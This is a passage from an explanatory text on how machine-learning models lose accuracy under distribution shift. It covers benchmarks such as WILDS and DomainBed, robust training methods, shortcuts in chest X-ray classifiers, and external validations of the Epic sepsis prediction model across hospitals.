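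Another method uses agreement between models to estimate accuracy on $Q$. Two classifiers agree on an image if they give it the same label, right or wrong, so agreement can be measured without knowing the correct labels. For many shifts, plotting agreement on $P$ against agreement on $Q$ for pairs of models gives nearly the same line as plotting accuracy for individual models. A line fitted to agreement can then be used to convert a model's known accuracy on $P$ into an estimate of its accuracy on $Q$.

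In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Many of the methods produce a score rather than an accuracy, so the researchers measured how well each one ranks models or datasets by their true accuracy. Most did well on artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, which earlier papers had used most often to evaluate them. They generally failed on natural shifts, including new camera locations, backgrounds, artistic styles and demographic groups.

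For some shifts, no method of this kind could succeed. In the earlier parcel firm example, driver shortages became common while the distances, weights and weekdays stayed the same. Any model's confidence would therefore have the same distribution as before, and any two models would agree just as often. Both methods would still give an estimate of 82% accuracy for the answer "on time" when the true figure had fallen to 42%.

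Work from 2026 has not removed this obstacle. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hazratian and Zia, 2026) does not even use inputs from the new conditions. It measures how a network's internal representations of familiar images cluster at different points in training. The main measure has a rank correlation of −0.88 with accuracy under shift, but the size of the representations alone correlates about as strongly, at −0.91. The tests use small networks and variants of CIFAR-10, and the measure is meant for comparing versions of a network within one training run, so it does not provide an estimate of the accuracy a user should expect.

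New conditions may also contain objects that belong to none of the model's classes, which the model should decline to label. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, studied methods that update a model on unlabelled images as they arrive. They used corrupted images, half of which belonged to unknown classes. Tent, a widely used method, labelled 85% of the known objects correctly when it had to answer every time. With a confidence threshold set to balance labelling known objects and rejecting unknown ones, it labelled 70% of the known objects correctly and rejected 60% of the unknown ones.

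## Training for unfamiliar data: the WILDS benchmark and its successors

Researchers have also tried to change how models are trained so that they lose less accuracy in new conditions. To compare such methods, they need datasets that record where each example came from. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten of these. Each example has an input $x$, an outcome $y$ and a *domain* $d$, such as a hospital, a camera, or a region and year. The training distribution is a mixture of the domains' distributions, $P=\sum_d q_d P_d$, where $q_d$ is the share of examples from domain $d$. Some of the datasets test a model on domains absent from training, while others test it on familiar domains and report its score on the one where it does worst, which is often a small minority in the training data.

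In one dataset, the task is to detect tumour in small squares cut from microscope images of lymph nodes. Accuracy was 93.2% on new squares from the training hospitals and 70.3% on squares from a hospital not used in training. Half the squares contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%, and the model's advantage over guessing fell by more than half. Earlier work on similar images suggests that the main cause is differences in how laboratories stain the tissue. Another dataset contains photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras. Models are scored by F1, which penalises both missed animals and false identifications, averaged so that rare species count as much as common ones. The score fell from 47.0 on the training cameras to 31.0 on new ones.

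A drop like this can overstate the harm done by the shift, because the new domain may be harder. For example, wheat grows more densely in some countries than in others, and densely packed heads are hard to pick out in a photograph even for a model trained on similar images. For the wheat dataset, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included images from the test countries, then scored both models on images from those countries. The second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so about 14 points of the loss come from unfamiliarity. The second model is also a practical check on $\lambda$ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, because it shows whether one rule can do well under both sets of conditions.

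Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance, so these gaps are not typical of shifts in general. They left out several shifts in online reviews, between product categories or between years, because the drops were modest.

### What the methods minimise

Let $R_d(h)$ be the average loss of a rule $h$ on examples from domain $d$. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation*, minimises the average over all the training examples:

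$$\min_h \sum_d q_d R_d(h).$$

A domain with 2% of the examples has 2% of the influence. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the loss in the worst domain instead:

$$\min_h \max_d R_d(h).$$

The group DRO algorithm measures the loss in each group, gives more weight to the groups with higher losses, adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss, and repeats. Suppose one rule is wrong on 4% of a majority group and 40% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the data, while another is wrong on 8% and 15%. Their average error rates are 7.6% and 8.7%, so ordinary training would select the first rule, while group DRO would select the second. If the data contain only these two groups, the second rule's error cannot exceed 15% however their proportions change, because an average is never higher than its largest component.

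*Invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, aims at new domains directly. It splits the model into a representation $\phi$, which turns the input into features, and a simple classifier $w$ that works on those features. It then minimises the total loss subject to a condition:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\sum_d R_d(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{where } w \text{ is the best classifier on } \phi \text{ in every domain } d.$$

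The earlier example of cows and camels shows what the condition does. The animal's shape indicates the right answer 85% of the time everywhere. Suppose the training photographs come equally from two regions, and the background is right 95% of the time in one and 80% in the other. The background is then right 87.5% of the time on average, so ordinary training would choose it over shape if it could use only one feature. But the odds that the background is right are 19 to 1 in the first region and 4 to 1 in the second, so no single classifier based on the background can be best in both. The odds for shape are the same in both regions, so shape satisfies the condition. If the background had been right 95% of the time in both regions, it would have satisfied the condition too, and IRM would not have rejected it.

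The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so programmers replace it with a penalty and must decide how heavily the penalty should count.

### Little gain over ordinary training

The table gives some of Koh and colleagues' results. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for the wildlife cameras, where they are F1 scores.

| Test under shift | In-distribution, ordinary training | Ordinary training | Group DRO | IRM |
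|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 | 64.2 |
| Wildlife, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 | 15.1 |
| Land use from satellites, later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.8 | 30.0 |
| Toxic online comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 | 66.3 |

Only the comments dataset shows a clear gain. There the model must recognise toxic comments equally well whichever demographic group they mention, and all the groups appear in the training data. Group DRO has a guarantee for this situation, but its worst-group accuracy was still 22 points below the ordinary model's average. Koh and colleagues attribute IRM's gain to their implementation, which showed the model more examples from the minority groups. In the tumour dataset, scores varied by six to eight points between repeated runs, so the ranking of the methods there is weak evidence of which works best.

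*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) reports a similar result on DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods under equal conditions, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Their ordinarily trained models also beat the best published results on four datasets where researchers had claimed progress with specialised methods. They suspect that these gains come from a larger network, careful tuning, and random cropping and recolouring of the training images.

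The comparison depends heavily on how researchers choose the final model. Every method has settings, such as the weight of IRM's penalty, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method. They applied three selection rules. The first picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the omitted domains. The third uses labelled images from the test domain. One of the seven datasets consists of coloured digits, and the relation between colour and label changes between its domains.

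| Selection by accuracy on | Coloured digits, ordinary | Coloured digits, IRM | All seven datasets, ordinary | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| A training domain left out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| The test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

IRM's large advantage on the digits appears only when models are selected on the test domain. A model that ignores colour scores worse on the training domains, where colour helps, so selecting on those domains tends to discard the models IRM is designed to produce. Selecting on the test domain avoids this but requires labelled data from it, which a developer could use for training instead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without its own selection rule is incomplete.

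For WILDS, Koh and colleagues selected models by their performance on a separate set of domains, such as cameras used for neither training nor testing. This worked at least as well as selecting on domains seen in training, whereas in DomainBed, selecting on a left-out domain worked worse. One possible reason is that WILDS usually has many more domains. Performance on a few dozen unfamiliar cameras is decent evidence of how a model will do on the next one. In DomainBed, a model might be selected by its performance on cartoons, which is poor evidence of how it will do on photographs.

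### Equal scores, different models

Even after a developer has settled on a training method and a selection rule, chance may still determine which model they get. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. They trained 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other random parts of training. Accuracy on ImageNet was 75.9%, with a spread of 0.11 points, but the copies differed substantially in how well they classified shifted images.

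Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, $I$ people out of $N$ are infected, $S$ are still susceptible, each infection lasts $D$ days on average, and $\beta$ is the rate of transmission:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I-\frac{I}{D}.$$

Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, and we can estimate only this difference from the early data. A transmission rate of $\beta=0.2$ with infections lasting $D=10$ days gives growth of 0.1 a day, and so does $\beta=0.6$ with $D=2$. Both fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 1.5%. D'Amour and colleagues show that the forecast depends on the value of $D$ at which the fitting program happens to start.

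The same problem arises with real people. D'Amour and colleagues predicted eye pressure from genetic variants in UK Biobank, a large British health dataset. Many variants are closely correlated, so researchers group them into clusters and keep one from each to represent the rest. The team built 1,000 models, varying the representatives rather than the random seed. The models had similar errors on held-out British participants, but their errors varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.135, so choosing a model for non-British participants by its error on British ones would have been little better than choosing at random. This is compatible with the straight lines in *Accuracy on the Line*, which are little help in comparing models that are nearly tied.

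In underspecification, some of the equally good models would transfer well, but nothing in the procedure favours them. A developer can test the candidates on deliberately altered or unusual inputs and keep the ones that pass, without giving up ordinary accuracy. This makes underspecification more hopeful than the case of a shortcut that raises the held-out score, since every model with a top score will use that shortcut. The problem may also be smaller when the training data are varied. On eight of the WILDS datasets, the spread between repeated runs averaged 2.6 points under shift, only slightly more than the 2.0 points in distribution. Koh and colleagues suggest that having several training domains, and selecting models on unfamiliar ones, may be the reason.

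### Tables of data on people

A photograph of a cow usually contains enough information to determine its label, but a table row about a person rarely does. Two teachers of the same age with the same degree may earn very different salaries because they live in different states. A model with no column for local pay is in the same position as the parcel firm, and $P(y\mid x)$ changes when the model is moved from one state to the other.

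Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in several tabular datasets and found that changes in $P(y\mid x)$ were the most common. They built a testbed, WhyShift, in which each comparison is labeled with the kind of shift involved. The prevalence of $P(y\mid x)$ shifts limits what reweighting and group DRO can achieve, because neither method adds variables that are missing from the data.

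*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compares methods more widely, on yes-or-no predictions in areas such as health, finance and education. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy again had a nearly linear relationship. Methods designed for robustness could narrow the gap, but they also lowered in-distribution accuracy. The size of the gap was also strongly related to the amount of label shift, the change in how often the outcome occurred.

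Accuracy can also differ between groups for reasons other than distribution shift. Koh and colleagues used records of pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon to predict who had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and places. But training a separate model for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, the groups with the lowest accuracy, did not help, and they already made up more than 90% of the stops. The likelier explanation is that their records are noisier, possibly because of biased policing, and more data of the same kind would not fix that.

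### Do causal features travel better?

If relations between inputs and outcomes change so often, it seems sensible to use only the relations that have a reason to stay the same. This is the case for causal models. Suppose income $y$ depends on schooling $c$ and on other influences $e$, and that rent $s$ depends on income:

$$y=c+e,\qquad s=y+n.$$

In the training city, let $e$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $n$, which covers everything else that affects rent, have mean 0 and variance 0.25. The variables $c$, $e$ and $n$ are independent. The best prediction from schooling alone is $c$, with a mean squared error of 1. The best prediction from both features is $0.2c+0.8s$, with an error of 0.2.

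If both predictors are used in a city where the variance of $n$ is $v$, perhaps because some tenants have controlled rents, the causal predictor's error is still 1. It would also stay at 1 if the new city had more graduates, or if rents had nothing to do with income, because none of these changes affects how schooling produces income. The other predictor's error becomes $0.04+0.64v$, which grows without limit as $v$ increases. A causal predictor is therefore safer when anything except the mechanism behind the outcome may change arbitrarily. It is also the only one of the two that can predict how expanding schooling would affect a city's incomes.

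Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the practical version of this argument in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* They used tables on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each covering several domains. For every task, they identified the features that plausibly influence the outcome, trained one predictor on those and another on all the features, and compared the two in a new domain. The predictor trained on all the features was more accurate in every task, in both familiar and new domains. The predictor trained only on the causal features also lost at least as much accuracy in the new domain. Predictors trained with methods inspired by causality did no better than ordinary predictors restricted to the causal features.

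The example of the two cities suggests how this can happen. The predictor that uses rent becomes the worse one only when $v$ exceeds 1.5, six times its value in training, and most real shifts may be milder than that. The causal guarantee also assumes that the unmeasured influences $e$ keep the same distribution. If wages in the new city are higher for everyone, so that $e$ has mean $m$, the errors are

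$$\text{schooling only: } 1+m^2,\qquad \text{both features: } 0.04(1+m^2)+0.64v.$$

With $m=1$ and rents as noisy as before, these are 2 and 0.24. Rent helps because it reflects the higher wages that nobody recorded. So an effect of the outcome may be more useful in the new domain than a true cause when missing variables cause much of the shift, as they can in tabular data about people.

Sorting features into causes and non-causes involves judgement, but Nastl and Hardt found the result robust to misclassified features. A more serious limit is that they compared only existing domains. The result does not cover deliberate changes that break the link between the outcome and its effects, and the causal argument still holds for such changes.

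### Generative classifiers and built-in symmetry

Some recent work changes the model without requiring domain labels. An ordinary classifier learns $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, instead train a model of $P(x\mid y)$, the probability of the input given each label, and choose the label with the highest $P(x\mid y)P(y)$. For images, they use a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from pictures of a stated class. To classify a picture, they add noise to it, have the model remove the noise under each possible label, repeat this many times, and choose the label with the smallest average error.

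They reason that once an ordinary classifier has learned to use the background as a shortcut to the right answer for most of the training photographs, its loss on them is close to zero and it has little left to learn from them. A generative model must still account for the animal, because the animal is part of the picture.

They tested this on three WILDS datasets, on Waterbirds, where the background is misleading for some birds, and on CelebA, where hair colour is correlated with gender. In the table, "shifted" means a new hospital for the tumour dataset and the worst group for the others. The shifted satellite images also come from later years.

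| Dataset | Ordinary, in distribution | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, in distribution | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Tumours | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxic comments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

These gains are larger and more consistent than those from earlier methods, but they need qualifying. On the comments, the generative classifier's accuracy was 8 points higher in the worst group but 11 points lower on average. Group DRO had reached 70.0% in the worst group in WILDS, though with a different network and with group labels. On CelebA, balancing the classes alone gave 68.9%. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, the generative models were further up the same line as the ordinary ones, so they showed no effective robustness there.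 Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch, so it is unclear how the method compares with classifiers that start from large pretrained networks. They also describe the computation needed to run generative classifiers as impractically high at present. In a simplified mathematical setting, the advantage reversed when the genuine feature became noisier, because the generative method favours whichever features are most consistent.

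Another approach builds a known regularity into the network. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) modified a standard image network so that a quarter-turn of the picture only rearranges its internal features in a fixed way. This makes the network *equivariant* to quarter-turns, so it does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each of four orientations. Trained from scratch on nine datasets, it was on average 10.3 points more accurate than the original network.

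The symmetric network kept its lead over the ordinary one on data from other sources. It led by 15.3 points for pet breeds, 2.3 for tumours at other hospitals and 1.5 for scenes, compared with 15.2, 1.8 and 2.7 on familiar data. The symmetry therefore seems to have made the network better overall without giving it any special resistance to shift. The advantage also shrank by almost 10 points for each tenfold increase in training data. When Hölzl and colleagues first trained both networks on ImageNet, the ordinary one led by 2.8 points on average across the nine datasets and by 4.5 on ImageNet-V2.

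## Hospital models at new hospitals: chest X-rays and sepsis

Medical researchers call a model's performance *internal* when it is measured on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data, and *external* when it is measured at other hospitals. The tumour images in WILDS showed how large the gap between the two can be. Studies of chest X-rays and sepsis alerts reveal more about its causes, which include differences between patients, information missing from the records, and disagreement over who counts as ill.

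### A network that recognises the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and held back a fifth of the patients for testing. They used the Indiana images only for external testing.

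Their measure was the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of ill patients that a model flags against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging is loosened. The AUC, also used for the online retailer's model, is the probability that a random ill patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

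| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two networks that were each trained at one hospital scored 0.055 and 0.085 lower when tested at the other. The Indiana figures are less certain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. For the network trained on both hospitals, the 95% interval in Indiana runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

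Training on both hospitals made almost no difference to the AUC at Mount Sinai and slightly lowered it at the NIH, yet the AUC on the pooled images, 0.931, is far above the AUC at either hospital. This is because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. As a result, 91% of all the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we draw one image with pneumonia and one without at random, 73% of the time the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A network can rank such a pair correctly just by telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

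A network trained to identify which hospital a chest X-ray came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect that small differences in scanning, image processing and compression made this possible.

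### When the shortcut pays

Using the hospital as evidence improves predictions under the training distribution. The odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high for a Mount Sinai image as for an NIH image, so an algorithm that minimises average error will favour a network that uses the hospital as evidence. This leads to errors at a third hospital, where the same token or compression pattern has no such connection with pneumonia.

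To test whether networks use the difference, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH (%) | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai (%) | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
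| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network trained on the balanced set scored worst internally and best in Indiana, so a developer choosing by internal score would have rejected it. Indiana had so few cases that the intervals for its scores overlap, so the decline in those scores is weaker evidence than the growing gap between the internal and Indiana scores.

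Balancing the disease rate between hospitals removes this shortcut, but similar ones can exist within a hospital. Another network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

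Differences in patients and labels, as well as shortcuts, may explain some of the loss between hospitals. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. All the labels were based on radiologists' reports, but curators assigned them by hand for the Indiana collection, and software assigned them for the other two. At Mount Sinai, the software counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than elsewhere. A network could detect the same shadows equally well in both places and still score worse where the standard was different. Zech and colleagues could not separate these causes.

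Early detectors for COVID-19 could use an even stronger shortcut, because the X-rays with and without the disease came from different periods. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used 655 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and 1,069 older X-rays, taken before the disease emerged, of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. The older X-rays could not show COVID-19, but a network that could recognise when an image was taken would classify every one correctly. The paper also describes an investigation by DeGrave and colleagues, which found that the detectors classified most X-rays based on regions outside the lungs. The investigation used networks that generate artificial images and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output.

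*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives other examples, including pen marks beside skin lesions. Its experiments are on collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a drain into the chest. A drain is easier to see than a slight collapse, and performance fell on two public X-ray collections when the researchers excluded images with drains. Zech and colleagues note that external validation may miss a shortcut like this, because other hospitals use drains too. A model that relied on drains would fail on patients who had just arrived at an emergency department and didn't have one yet, which is when a diagnosis is most useful.

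### Asthma and the missing treatment

In a well-known case from the mid-1990s, the records did not include the treatment at all. An American project was comparing ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

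Treatment is the unmodelled variable $u$ here. Suppose 5% of asthmatic pneumonia patients die if they get intensive care and 25% die if they stay at home, and nearly all those in the records got intensive care. A model would correctly predict a death rate of about 5%, as long as doctors kept treating asthmatics the same way. But if a hospital used the prediction to send them home, it would change $P(u\mid x)$, and 25% of them would die. Neither a held-out test nor external validation at a hospital with the same policy towards asthmatics would reveal the danger.

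The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up the patient's features with a weight for each. The project still chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the weight and correct it. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network too, such as retraining it without that feature, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had thought to look for. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get more aggressive treatment, and a network might therefore rate them as safe to send home.

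Caruana and colleagues later tried a model that is both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a small number of terms for pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j),$$

where $p$ is the probability of death. On records of 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died, its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Doctors can inspect each curve on a chart. The charts showed the asthma effect again, along with apparent protection from chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which may also reflect earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete such a term or redraw it. Deleting it only sets the effect of asthma to zero, however, and the records contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care. An estimate of the true effect would have to come from medical knowledge.

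### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's organs, and prompt treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, developed a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version. That version is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

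Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Doctors gave most of these septic patients timely antibiotics anyway. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics, one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

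Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. A higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also argued that in real use the model would probably have identified 183 patients staff might otherwise have missed.

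The choice of threshold can explain the number of alerts but not the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of cases. The model might have helped the 183 patients, but a hospital would have to weigh that benefit against alerts in nearly 7,000 hospitalisations.

Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, which better explains part of the gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team counted cases that either met a federal surveillance definition or had diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ damage. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but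 that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. A model trained on Epic's definition learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and they sometimes miss it.

A study of nine hospitals in one network, described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be hard to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

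### Predictions before doctors act

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how well the model performs before clinicians start treating a patient for sepsis. They studied 77,582 patients and found an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*. When they kept only predictions from before the first sign of treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, which is no better than guessing (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

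Suppose doctors order a blood culture for 80% of the patients who will meet the criteria for sepsis and for 20% of the others. A model that only detected the order would have an AUC of 0.8. Before the order its AUC would be 0.5, and afterwards its alert would tell the doctor who placed the order nothing new, because the model relies on that doctor's own judgement. The model may work equally well at every hospital where doctors order cultures for the same reasons, so testing it on new patients would not reveal the problem. In Smith's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Tjandra says that data collected after a clinician suspects sepsis can make a model look strong without helping anyone in practice.

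### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. It used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require signs of organ dysfunction together with a suspected infection. An infection counted as suspected if the patient had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics within a set period.

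To compare the hospitals, they found the score at each one that would catch 60% of cases.

| Health system | AUC | AUC before clinicians acted | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients with sepsis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25 |
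| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20 |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its performance dropped only slightly when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. But a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own data beforehand, so the results do not show how it performs without that step.

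The original version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the same four systems. Since the model and the definition of sepsis were the same everywhere, the 0.19 spread must come from differences in the patients and in how each hospital treats and records them. The new version's performance also varied by site, and Wong, Currey and colleagues note that it did better where more cases began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay tends to be more complicated.

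The new version also cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without blood count results, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no results available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan. At a threshold where the model catches 60% of the remaining Michigan cases before onset, it therefore catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

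Sepsis alerts remain a burden for staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that many validations score each patient once, whereas staff see many scores per patient. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted each score separately, they found 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

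### One set of patients, three definitions

Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They trained it on about 250,000 local encounters from 2023, then ran it on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024 without showing the scores to clinicians. They judged the scores against three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, which they had used to train the model, a federal definition for reporting hospital quality, and the CDC's definition for surveillance.

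| Definition | Encounters with sepsis (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9 | 0.89 |
| Federal quality reporting | 1.2 | 0.94 |
| CDC surveillance | 2.0 | 0.85 |

For the same patients and model, changing the definition moved the AUC by 0.09, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest AUCs Epic reported for the first version.

The overall AUC also depends on which patients are compared. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. The model could get much of its score by ranking people who were ill enough to be admitted above people who went home. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all encounters. This resembles the pooled X-rays, where a difference between hospitals raised the score, although severity of illness,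 unlike the hospital's metal token, is medically relevant. A doctor on a ward needs to know which admitted patients are developing sepsis, and 0.89 overstates how much the model would help with that.

It is uncertain how well the model performs before clinicians suspect sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC when they kept only predictions made before orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics, and they conclude that the model does not degrade before clinicians recognise sepsis. But the AUC fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate test, which doctors also order when they suspect sepsis. Their measure of precision rose at the same time, so the restriction may have changed the mix of patients as well as the information available to the model.

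A model can correctly warn of sepsis before its defined onset and still be too late to change treatment, because clinicians may want to start antibiotics even earlier. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3. At one balanced threshold, the model at Mass General Brigham gave a median warning of 3.4 hours before onset. The two figures come from different cases, so they can't be directly subtracted.

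### Testing at the hospital that will use the model

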